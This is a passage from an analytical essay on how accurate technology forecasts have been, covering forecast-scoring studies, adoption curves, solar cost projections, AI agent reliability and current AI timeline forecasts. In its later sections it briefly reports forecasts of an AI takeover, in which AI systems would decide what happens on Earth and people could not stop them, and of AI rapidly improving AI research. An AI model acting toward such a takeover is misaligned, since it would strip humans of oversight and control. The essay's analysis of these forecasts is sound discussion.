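Karnofsky's sample is better for judging ordinary forecasters, because futurists often become famous through sweeping claims. But whether 44% is a good score depends on how hard the predictions were, and nobody measured that by asking other people the same questions at the time.

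### Forecasts too vague to score

Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Mullins's study, found its results hard to learn from. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists seven problems, including the lack of a benchmark. The most basic is vagueness. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was specific enough to score, and was about 10 parts per million too high. But a 1964 forecast of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000 cannot be scored, because it could mean one vaccine against everything, one vaccine against several diseases, or wide use of ordinary vaccines.

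Mullins excluded only eight of 769 forecasts as too vague, but 41% of the verified ones took at least moderate interpretation to check. Some seemed to predict things that already existed. The 1964 report forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and had little incentive to be accurate if nobody planned to check. Muehlhauser therefore thinks we can learn little from past forecasts about how well people can predict ten or more years ahead. Five-year forecasts are easier to study, since researchers can collect new ones and wait for the results, but many of those from 2015–2019 have the same problems.

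### Self-grading and selective memory

Some published success rates come from the forecasters themselves. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, makes technology predictions each year and grades them near the year's end. It gave its 2020 predictions a B− overall, and none of the 12 got less than a C+ (IEEE Computer Society, 2020). Delivery drones got a grade between B and C, although the committee had predicted wide adoption and admitted that this had not happened.

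IEEE Computer Society's *Success in the Rear View* (2024) gives a committee's predictions for 21 technologies an A, because the ratings for 20 of them changed by less than one standard deviation between the original report and the final scorecard. But the same committee produced both sets of ratings, so this mainly shows that its members had not changed their minds much. The predictions also looked only a year ahead.

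Forecasters can seem more or less accurate than they were, depending on which of their predictions people remember. In 1964 Asimov described the world of 2014, and in 2014 the press widely called his description highly accurate. He correctly predicted that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, but he also wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground.

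### How long adoption takes

Historical adoption rates provide a way to check forecasts without relying on anyone's judgment of whether they came true. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn estimated how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies after their invention. The average across 166 countries and two centuries was 45 years, though newer technologies spread faster. A forecast of wide use within five years is much more plausible for a technology that has existed for decades than for a recent invention. The average overstates the delay for a company in a rich country today, since it includes poor countries and old technologies such as steamships.

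*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis, examines the shape of diffusion curves in 120 historical cases. Adoption was consistently asymmetric, whereas the logistic curve is symmetric, and the more flexible Bertalanffy–Richards curve predicted later data better. With the kind of asymmetry Wagenvoort found, growth peaks before the halfway point and the last stretch takes longer. Adoption of a technology that has reached nearly half of its eventual users may therefore already be slowing down when a forecaster using a logistic curve expects another year or two of acceleration.

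In Wagenvoort's tests, fitted curves tended to level off too low even with data on the first 30% of the path. This error matters less over five years than over twenty, because a technology in its early stages is still far from its ceiling. A more serious limitation for forecasting new technologies is that Wagenvoort kept only cases with a complete S-curve, so the 120 cases can show how successful technologies spread but not how likely a new one is to succeed.

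### The hype cycle

Gartner, the market research firm, has published its "hype cycle" since 1995. In this model, expectations of a new technology climb to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", and then slowly recover as people learn to use the technology. The model resembles Amara's law but adds the collapse in expectations.

Few technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle from start to finish. Mullany (2016), in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*, reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 onwards. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved through the stages roughly as the cycle describes. More than 50 appeared in only one year's chart. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full cycle, and that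 six in ten of those that fall into the "trough of disillusionment" never recover.

Neither estimate is precise. Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by judgement and may drop one from a chart to make room for another. But the evidence is good enough to reject the common use of the model to treat disappointment with a technology as a sign of later success. If the Economist is right, a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to recover.

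### Solar power

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasts that were too cautious. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast its cost would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. The cost fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade. At 2.6% a year, a fall of that size would have taken about 60 years.

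The International Energy Agency made a similar mistake about growth, repeatedly projecting in its yearly outlooks that new solar installations would level off, when in fact they kept rising. Many of these projections were scenarios that assumed certain policies, but that hardly explains why all 2,905 cost projections were wrong in the same direction.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested whether simple models would have done better than experts on the costs of six energy technologies. One model assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The other, Wright's law, assumes that it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles:

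cost = a × (total units produced so far)^(−b)

Here a and b are constants estimated from past data. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, a tenfold increase cuts it by about half. The researchers used both models to make forecasts from past years, then compared these forecasts and the experts' estimates with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges included the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer. Both the models and the experts still underestimated progress for almost every technology.

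These models need a long series of measurements. Such a series exists for solar panels because factories have made similar panels in growing numbers for decades. A manager who tried to predict in 2017 how much AI would change a company's products had no comparable data. Even with good data, the range of likely outcomes can be wide. Wagenvoort's central forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 470,000.

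### The likely error over five years

The best available estimate, from Fye and colleagues, is that a forecast with a clear event and a date about five years away has a little under a 40% chance of being right to within a year and a half. Mullins's result for technology is similar, at 37%, with a margin of about 8 percentage points either way from sampling alone.

The overall success rate of 35% is also uncertain because Mullins could not verify 326 of the 761 forecasts that were specific enough to check. The rate would fall to 20% if all of those had failed and rise to 63% if all had succeeded. The true rate is probably below 35%, because an event that happened usually leaves more evidence than one that didn't.

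The size of the error is harder to estimate. For events that did happen, the forecasts in Mullins's data missed by an average of six years, perhaps a quarter to a third of the typical horizon. If errors shrink in proportion to the horizon, a five-year forecast would miss by one or two years. Up to 44% of the events in Mullins's sample had not happened, so there is also a substantial chance that a forecast event will not happen anywhere near the predicted date.

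Forecasts of adoption and impact are probably less accurate than the forecasts in these studies, many of which were only about what technology would be able to do. The science-fiction writers were less accurate about how technology would interact with the economy and culture than about the technology itself. An accuracy rate of 40% is therefore probably too high an estimate for the forecasts of 2015–2019, which were mostly about whole industries changing.

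## Why adoption took longer than forecast

Most of the eight forecasts put adoption or its benefits too early. A good explanation of these delays should also account for the exceptions, such as 5G phones, which spread faster than the industry expected.

### Electric motors in factories

One explanation is that a technology pays off only after complementary investment in the skills, data, processes and equipment it needs. The economic historian Paul David based the best-known version of this explanation on electricity. David (1990) pointed out that in 1899, twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories at the time, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Their share passed 50% in about 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

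In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Factories that bought electric motors usually kept the shafts and used one motor for each group of machines. The larger gains came from putting a separate motor on every machine, a change that *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces from 1880 to 1930. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Staff could also alter one department without stopping the rest.

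David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that factory owners waited to electrify because their old factories still worked, so replacing them did not pay. Electricity from power stations also became much cheaper only after about 1914. American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for some thirty years, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

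On a logistic curve, the spread of electric power in factories had a steepness k of about 0.15 from 1899 to 1919 and about 0.14 over the next ten years. Executives' forecasts in 2016 and 2017 of how fast companies would digitise and adopt AI implied values of 0.33 and 0.35, more than twice as high. Because k for electric power barely changed, faster adoption can't explain the productivity surge of the 1920s. A better explanation is that factories began to use their motors differently.

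David and Wright warn against attributing the reorganisation of factories to electricity alone. Mass immigration from Europe ended after 1914, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher in real terms than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. The parallel with electricity therefore supports the claim that factories take a long time to reorganise, but it doesn't establish a standard forty-year delay for forecasters to apply to AI.

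### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) used this idea to model productivity statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve*. In an invented example, a company of 100 people makes goods worth $10 million a year. It buys new software and assigns ten people for a year to clean up data, train colleagues and redesign jobs. Output falls to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten people have produced something valuable, but statisticians do not count it as output. The next year the ten return to their normal work and output rises to $10.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 17%, although the company is only 5% more productive than before it bought the software.

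Productivity statistics therefore understate progress while companies are building up these hidden assets and overstate it once the assets start to raise output. In the final version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level if the hidden assets associated with computers and software were counted.

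However, the J-curve did not explain why productivity growth had slowed after 2004. In the 2018 version, correcting for hidden assets increased the slowdown from 1.23 percentage points a year in the official figures to 1.68, because companies had also been building such assets in the 1990s. This estimate assumes that each dollar of software or hardware always came with the same amount of hidden investment.

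Evidence also suggests that some of the early loss is real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers about AI in 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT. The researchers scored each plant on how widely it used AI. In 2021, plants one standard deviation higher on this score were 1.33% less productive than otherwise similar plants. Plants that used more AI also had more half-finished goods waiting between stages of production, bought more robots and cut staff.

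A second method gave a far larger loss of about 44%. It compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not, since the latter used more AI. The result applies only to plants whose decision depended on such expertise, about 3% of the sample, and it would be wrong if the two groups also differed in some other way that affects productivity. The average loss is uncertain, but it was probably more than 1.33%, because well-run plants are more likely to adopt AI, which makes its effect look better than it is.

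Plants at least 25 years old lost the most. As they adopted AI, many dropped management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line staff. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' loss to this.

Firms that used AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years, as the J-curve predicts. But this comparison covers only firms that survived, and the period includes the pandemic, when firms with better software may have coped better for reasons unrelated to the J-curve.

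Complementary investment explains well why smart factories took longer than forecast. More than half of PwC's respondents expected to recover their investment within two years, a period in which the J-curve predicts losses. It also helps explain why firms adopted AI slowly until chatbots arrived, since most earlier business uses required a company to prepare its own data. It explains little about the delay in self-driving cars, because passengers don't have to reorganise anything to take a robotaxi. Most of that delay came from the cars themselves.

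The theory is also hard to refute, because supporters can interpret poor early results as the bottom of the curve. To test it, researchers would have to follow all adopters, including those that close or abandon the technology, for a period fixed in advance.

### Reliability over many steps

If a process has n steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole process succeeds with probability

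P = pⁿ

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a less than even chance of completing a task once the task reaches 69 steps. To complete a 20-step task 99% of the time, an agent has to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to that level means removing 99 of every 100 errors, and a demonstration shows almost nothing about how much of this work remains.

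Suppose an audience thinks a machine is equally likely to be 95% or 99% reliable per step, and then watches it complete 20 steps perfectly. A 95% reliable machine would do this 36% of the time, so the audience should raise its estimate that the machine is 99% reliable from 50% to only 70%. If the company made five attempts and showed the best, even a 95% reliable machine would have had an 89% chance of producing a perfect run, and the estimate should rise to only 53%.

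*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. Each model attempted the same 467 tasks five times. The models all completed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share they completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. A presenter who showed only the best of five attempts at each task could make the weakest model look almost as good as the strongest.

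The same test shows that the formula can be too pessimistic. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single tasks, so by the formula it should have completed about 35% of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. This is partly because the scoring did not check every intermediate step. The steps were also not independent, since a model that handled the start of a chain tended to handle the rest.

Agents can also recover from mistakes, though not reliably. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which an agent's edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long tasks to 44% in the last third.

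Other evidence suggests that errors become less frequent as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's risk of failure was constant for each minute a human would need for the task. If so, tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about 3.1 times shorter than those it completes half the time. In the data Ord used, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they were four to six times shorter. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls during a task. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the same pattern would appear if the risk stayed constant within each task but some tasks were harder than others.

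AI models can perform better on average without becoming much more reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured whether 15 models behaved consistently, handled small changes and predicted when they were likely to fail. These measures improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy rose much more.

Self-driving cars took longer than forecast mainly because they were hard to make reliable. Researchers can test a machine in a few places and fix whatever goes wrong there, but customers use it in many more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues quote Alexander Kleiner, an engineer who left academia for the robot maker iRobot. Kleiner said that most research results, including his own, came from a handful of test environments, while iRobot's products had to work in millions of homes.

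Unreliability does not always prevent adoption, however. Chatbots made frequent mistakes when they first became popular, but users could read an answer and discard it if it was bad, whereas a passenger in a driverless car cannot review the car's decisions before it acts on them. Reliability also has little to do with the nanotechnology forecasts, whose main fault was what they counted.

### Brooks's four time scales

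Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who put dates on his predictions, thinks that people confuse different stages of a technology's development. He argues in his August 2026 essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, that each stage moves at its own speed.

- **Research:** 10 to 20 years from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- **Hype:** a sudden rise from obscurity to daily coverage in the business press. Advertisements for AI agents covered San Francisco's buses within about a year.
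- **Deployment at scale:** typically 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- **Economic change:** more than 50 years of continuous use at scale.

Forecasters can easily assume that the later stages of adopting a technology will go as quickly as the early research. Researchers may improve a working laboratory method every six months, but a forecaster who expects customers to change that quickly will name a date far too early. Brooks saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987 and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Linux, a free operating system, began in 1991, and Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012.

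In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes a method for helping robots map their surroundings, which he and a French team invented independently and presented in 1985. A robot's estimate of its position drifts as it moves, but when it recognises a place it has already visited, it can correct the whole map. The method took about thirty years to become practical, partly because it needed cheap, powerful chips.

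Hinton clearly showed this confusion when he said to stop training radiologists, treating a forecast about software as if it settled how many doctors hospitals would need. IBM made a similar mistake by expecting a chip that worked in its laboratory to diagnose disease in healthy people within five years. Ericsson and Cisco made a different mistake when they forecast 50 billion connected devices. Companies already knew how to make most of these products, but Ericsson and Cisco misjudged how many there would be.

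A reader objected that the cycles were getting shorter, and that generative AI might take about 10 years where earlier technologies took 20 to 50. Brooks replied that everyone in the earlier examples had also believed their time was different, and that the reader just wanted to live in a special age. That may be true of some enthusiasts, but it doesn't show whether adoption has become faster.

The evidence on adoption mostly supports the reader's view. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies had spread faster than older ones. Since 2023, the share of firms using AI has grown at a rate (k) of about 0.5, more than three times the rate at which electric power spread through factories. Brooks could still be right about economic change, because most executives have not yet seen AI affect productivity. But Brooks chose the examples, and anyone looking for technologies that spread slowly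 can always find some.

### Forecasters with something to sell

Companies had commercial reasons to name early dates. General Motors and Tesla made their promises about robotaxis to investors, GE wanted customers for Predix, and consultancies sell advice on the technologies that their reports describe as urgent. If these incentives were the main cause of the errors, forecasters with nothing to sell should have done much better.

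| Forecast | Did the forecaster gain from high expectations? | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Car companies on self-driving cars | Yes | Much too early |
| Ericsson and Cisco on connected devices | Yes | More than twice too high |
| Ericsson and the GSMA on 5G subscriptions | Yes | Mostly too low |
| Robot makers' federation on installations | Yes | Too high, by 15% or less |
| Brooks on self-driving cars | Little | Mostly right about delay |
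| Hinton on radiology | Little | Too early |
| International Energy Agency on solar power | No | Far too low |
| Superforecasters on AI and mathematics | No | Far too low |
| Superforecasters on clean hydrogen | No | Too optimistic about cost |

Forecasters without an obvious stake also made large errors, in both directions. The robot makers had a stake but were fairly accurate.

The comparison is rough because these forecasters answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to experts and superforecasters. The experts may have had a mild stake, since many build careers on the technologies they study. They expected more progress than the superforecasters did in AI, hydrogen and carbon removal, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on the other two.

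Brooks's record on self-driving cars is the best evidence that independence makes forecasts more accurate, because the companies were forecasting the same technology at about the same time. But it is a single example, and the "no earlier than" format of his forecasts also helped his record.

Incentives probably influenced which forecasts became famous more than they influenced what people believed. The managers who expected AI to change their companies by 2022 had no AI to sell, but the consultancy that surveyed them sold advice about it, and its summary made their answers sound more certain.

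### Skills, culture and regulation

Employers have given their own reasons for slow change in two surveys. For its 2025 jobs report, the World Economic Forum asked them what would hold back the transformation of their businesses between 2025 and 2030. McElheran and colleagues report that managers of American factories were asked in 2021 what had prevented or delayed their use of AI.

| Obstacle | Employers, 2025 | Factory managers, 2021 |
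|---|---|---|
| Lack of skills | 63% | 12% (AI expertise) |
| Culture and resistance to change | 46% | 9% (employees' attitudes) |
| Regulation | 39% | About 1% (uncertainty about rules or standards) |
| Poor data and infrastructure | 32% | – |
| Shortage of capital or high cost | 26% | 43% |
| Unclear opportunities or uses | 25% | 28% |

The differences are too large to treat either list as the cause of slow adoption. The first survey covered companies in many industries and countries, including banks and hospitals, which face far more rules about software than a furniture factory. Heads of human resources have answered many of the Forum's surveys, and they may notice a shortage of skills more than a shortage of money. The first survey also covered business change in general, not only AI.

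In both groups, a quarter or more could not see a good use for the technology, and this is the point on which the groups agree most closely. This is awkward for forecasters who assumed that every company would benefit once it overcame some obstacles. A manager is right not to buy a technology that has no profitable use in their plant.

Managers' answers may understate the effect of regulation, because managers who have not yet found a use for AI in their factories won't have read the rules about it. Rules and permissions clearly mattered in radiology and private 5G. But permission alone was not enough, since driverless taxis arrived late in Texas even though the state allowed them.

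### The pandemic

COVID-19 sped up the adoption of some technologies and slowed the adoption of others. It made remote work and online shopping common within weeks, and governments paid for mRNA vaccines faster than any forecaster would have assumed in 2019. It also closed factories, delayed investment and contributed to a chip shortage that reduced car and electronics production.

Several forecasts were already falling short before the pandemic started, including those for connected devices, GE's Predix, General Motors' robotaxis, smart-factory productivity and robot installations in 2019.

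The early productivity losses from industrial AI also predate the pandemic. McElheran and colleagues compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017 and found a loss of about 2%.

Giving every forecast two extra years is another way to test whether the pandemic explains the delays. Ford would still have missed its date by at least three years, and Tesla by at least four. Employers' 2018 forecast of the share of work done by machines would probably still have been wrong. Hardly any of the forecasts would have come true with two more years. The pandemic better explains smaller errors, such as part of the shortfall in robot installations in 2021.

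### What spread quickly

Chatbots had three advantages that most of the other technologies lacked. They ran on computers and phones people already owned, employees could usually start using them without asking anyone, and those employees benefited as soon as they got a useful answer.

| Technology | Runs on existing devices? | Can a user start without permission? | Immediate benefit to one user? | Spread |
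|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Yes | Usually | Yes | Fast |
| Radiology software | Mostly | No | Sometimes | Moderate |
| AI in factory production | Partly | No | Rarely | Slow |
| Private 5G networks | No | No | Rarely | Slow |
| Robotaxis | No | No | Yes | Slow |
| 5G phones | No | Yes, where there is coverage | A little | Fast |

Phones with 5G and COVID-19 vaccines are exceptions. The phones spread quickly as people routinely replaced their old ones. The vaccines needed regulators' approval and new factories, but governments treated the need for them as an emergency.

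Brooks notes that copying software costs almost nothing if the machines already exist, but thinks software still typically takes 20 years to spread because companies have to change how they work. Linux was free and ran on ordinary computers, but Windows users who switched had to give up familiar programs. People could start using a chatbot without giving up programs, because they could use it alongside everything they already had.

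These advantages are easy to spot in hindsight, and the table includes only a few technologies. A fair test would be to rate new technologies on the same questions before anyone knows how fast they spread. The ratings would predict adoption better than impact, because an employee can start using a chatbot in a minute, but the employer may need years to reorganise the work around it.

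## What the record says about AI timelines

Many people who doubt that AI will soon transform the economy argue that past forecasts of technology transforming industry were usually too early, so forecasts about AI probably are too. This argument assumes that the past forecasts were in fact too early, that today's forecasts about AI are of the same kind, and that whatever delayed the older technologies will also delay AI.

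### Testing the argument

The argument that forecasts are over-optimistic is strongest for adoption and impact, which most forecasters of 2015–2019 expected too soon, and much weaker for capability. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected progress in mathematics to take decades longer than it did, and correcting their forecasts as a whole for over-optimism would have made them less accurate.

Some of today's AI forecasts resemble the pre-pandemic ones more than others do. A forecast that AI will settle most insurance claims by 2031 is similar to the forecasts about smart factories. A forecast that one laboratory will have an AI better at research than its own staff by 2028 is different, because the laboratory can use the AI itself without first persuading customers or satisfying an outside regulator. AI's unreliability over long tasks could delay both developments.

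Even where the argument holds, it only supports a later date. Driverless cars without a steering wheel entered paid service about five years after Ford's target. The same delay would move a forecast for 2028 to about 2033.

### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for expecting slow change. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent.

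Narayanan and Kapoor argue, as Brooks does, that invention, product development and adoption move at different speeds. In slides on the same work, Narayanan adds that tests of models don't establish whether products are useful. He and Kapoor expect adoption to trail capability by decades where mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations and regulators change slowly. If so, slow adoption will limit AI's impact however capable the models become.

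*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns readers who moved towards its view after the disappointing release of GPT-5 that they may have misunderstood it. The warning is consistent with the view, which is a theory about slow institutions and doesn't depend on any one model being poor. For the same reason, neither a brilliant model nor a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against the theory. Only the speed and effects of adoption can test it.

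Narayanan extended the argument to AI research in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research Claude was doing. He expects no sudden break even if AI did every task in most office jobs. He thinks people will hand AI whatever they can specify as a task, and the hard-to-define work between tasks will remain a human bottleneck. He cites programming as a precedent, because many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He also argues that researchers who all use similar models may come to have similar ideas, which would slow science as a whole even as each researcher gets more done.

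The programming example is good evidence about adoption, because software companies have fewer obstacles to using AI than almost anyone else. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a laboratory can measure whether a change improved its model.

### Slower forecasts with dates

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts probabilities on dates. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a November 2026 conversation between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the "AI 2027" scenario. They disagreed mainly about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and the cycle speeds up. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that this would happen within three years, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

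Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In 2025 Erdil and a colleague appeared in a segment of Patel's podcast titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, may not mean quite the same as full automation, but his forecast seems to have moved about 15 years earlier in under two years.

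Ramez Naam, a writer who predicted cheap solar power and batteries early, doubts that the cycle can sustain itself. He estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, but adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares benchmark results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The tasks that AI completes in their real work are far shorter than the benchmarks imply, and the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. Staff may also be giving the models shorter tasks than they could manage, so the data could understate what AI can do.

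*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) takes a position in between. Lambert, who trains language models, expects AI to surpass people within a few years at the engineering needed to run large experiments. That would make research much easier, but the resulting models would not be different in kind.

### AI's effect on AI research

The best evidence for faster progress comes from inside Anthropic, which let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data and interview its staff for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the speedup, as estimated from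 benchmark scores, at 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the report. Better models come from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally,

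research progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays fixed, tripling this progress takes nine times as much labour (3²), and doubling it takes four times as much. Cotra roughly estimates ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

These figures agree surprisingly well, but neither is a measurement. The formula is a simple assumption, and people may be poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion about causes. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who objected to this lack of rigour and others who thought spending on computing power explained the growth. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's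 founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's finding that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

METR's result also surprised forecasters who follow AI closely. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR is right, experts have again underestimated progress in capability.

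### Forecasts of rapid change

| Forecaster | Event | Chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | 10–20% | Before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% | Before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% | 2040 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Expected | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | Expected | 2030 |
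| Christiano | Superintelligence, if companies do not slow down | About a third | November 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 10% | November 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" | November 2029 |
| "AI 2027" team | AI that could replace a company's human researchers | Likely | During 2027 |
| "AI 2027" team | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% | Before 2028 |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced on 13 November 2026 that he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The table gives his new dates, though he thinks the first of his two events could be only months away and the second could come in 2027.

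Patel argues mainly from mathematics. He accepts that AI is much better at proving statements than at asking deep questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas an AI company mostly wants a method that improves its model, even if nobody knows why it works. Trying thousands of plausible ideas is therefore worth more to the company. The weak point of the comparison is that checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing a training method may take a large share of what a company has.

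Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, gave the starkest warning. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person facing the US military. He thought the chance would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. The one-year figures in the table come from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the same month.

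Christiano also said that there was no reference class for calculating such a risk, so any number was someone's opinion. This is a fair objection to dismissing his warning because robotaxis were late. It is equally a reason not to put much weight on exact numbers, including his.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

"AI 2027" is a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all programming at a leading company and then advances to superintelligence, both during 2027. The scenario included many measurable predictions, so it is easier to check than most.

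*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario with others, later raised the estimate to about 75%. At the 65% pace, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months, and the rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Those dates don't account for slower growth in computing power or for AI's help with research.

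Their forecasts have moved in both directions. In the winter of 2025–26, Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than give it up. By April 2026 the median had moved to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), partly because new models could complete longer programming tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small further change in August, and acknowledged that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any length does.

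METR's report then prompted a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. The team defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given an even chance that one would arrive before 2029. In November the whole team thought one was likely to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

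Simple extrapolations gave the team dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These dates are very uncertain because the methods rely on a few months of data and largely on one company, and because the team could not establish why its earlier model had been wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%.

### Two different questions

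Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasters are predicting different events. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly forecast how quickly AI will change ordinary organisations, while Patel, Christiano and the "AI 2027" team mainly forecast what a few companies will be able to build. Both groups could be largely right if, for example, a superhuman AI researcher existed in 2028 but most hospitals still had doctors sign every scan report.

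oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but thinks that is the wrong question. According to *ai is not normal technology*, another version of the essay, AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies.

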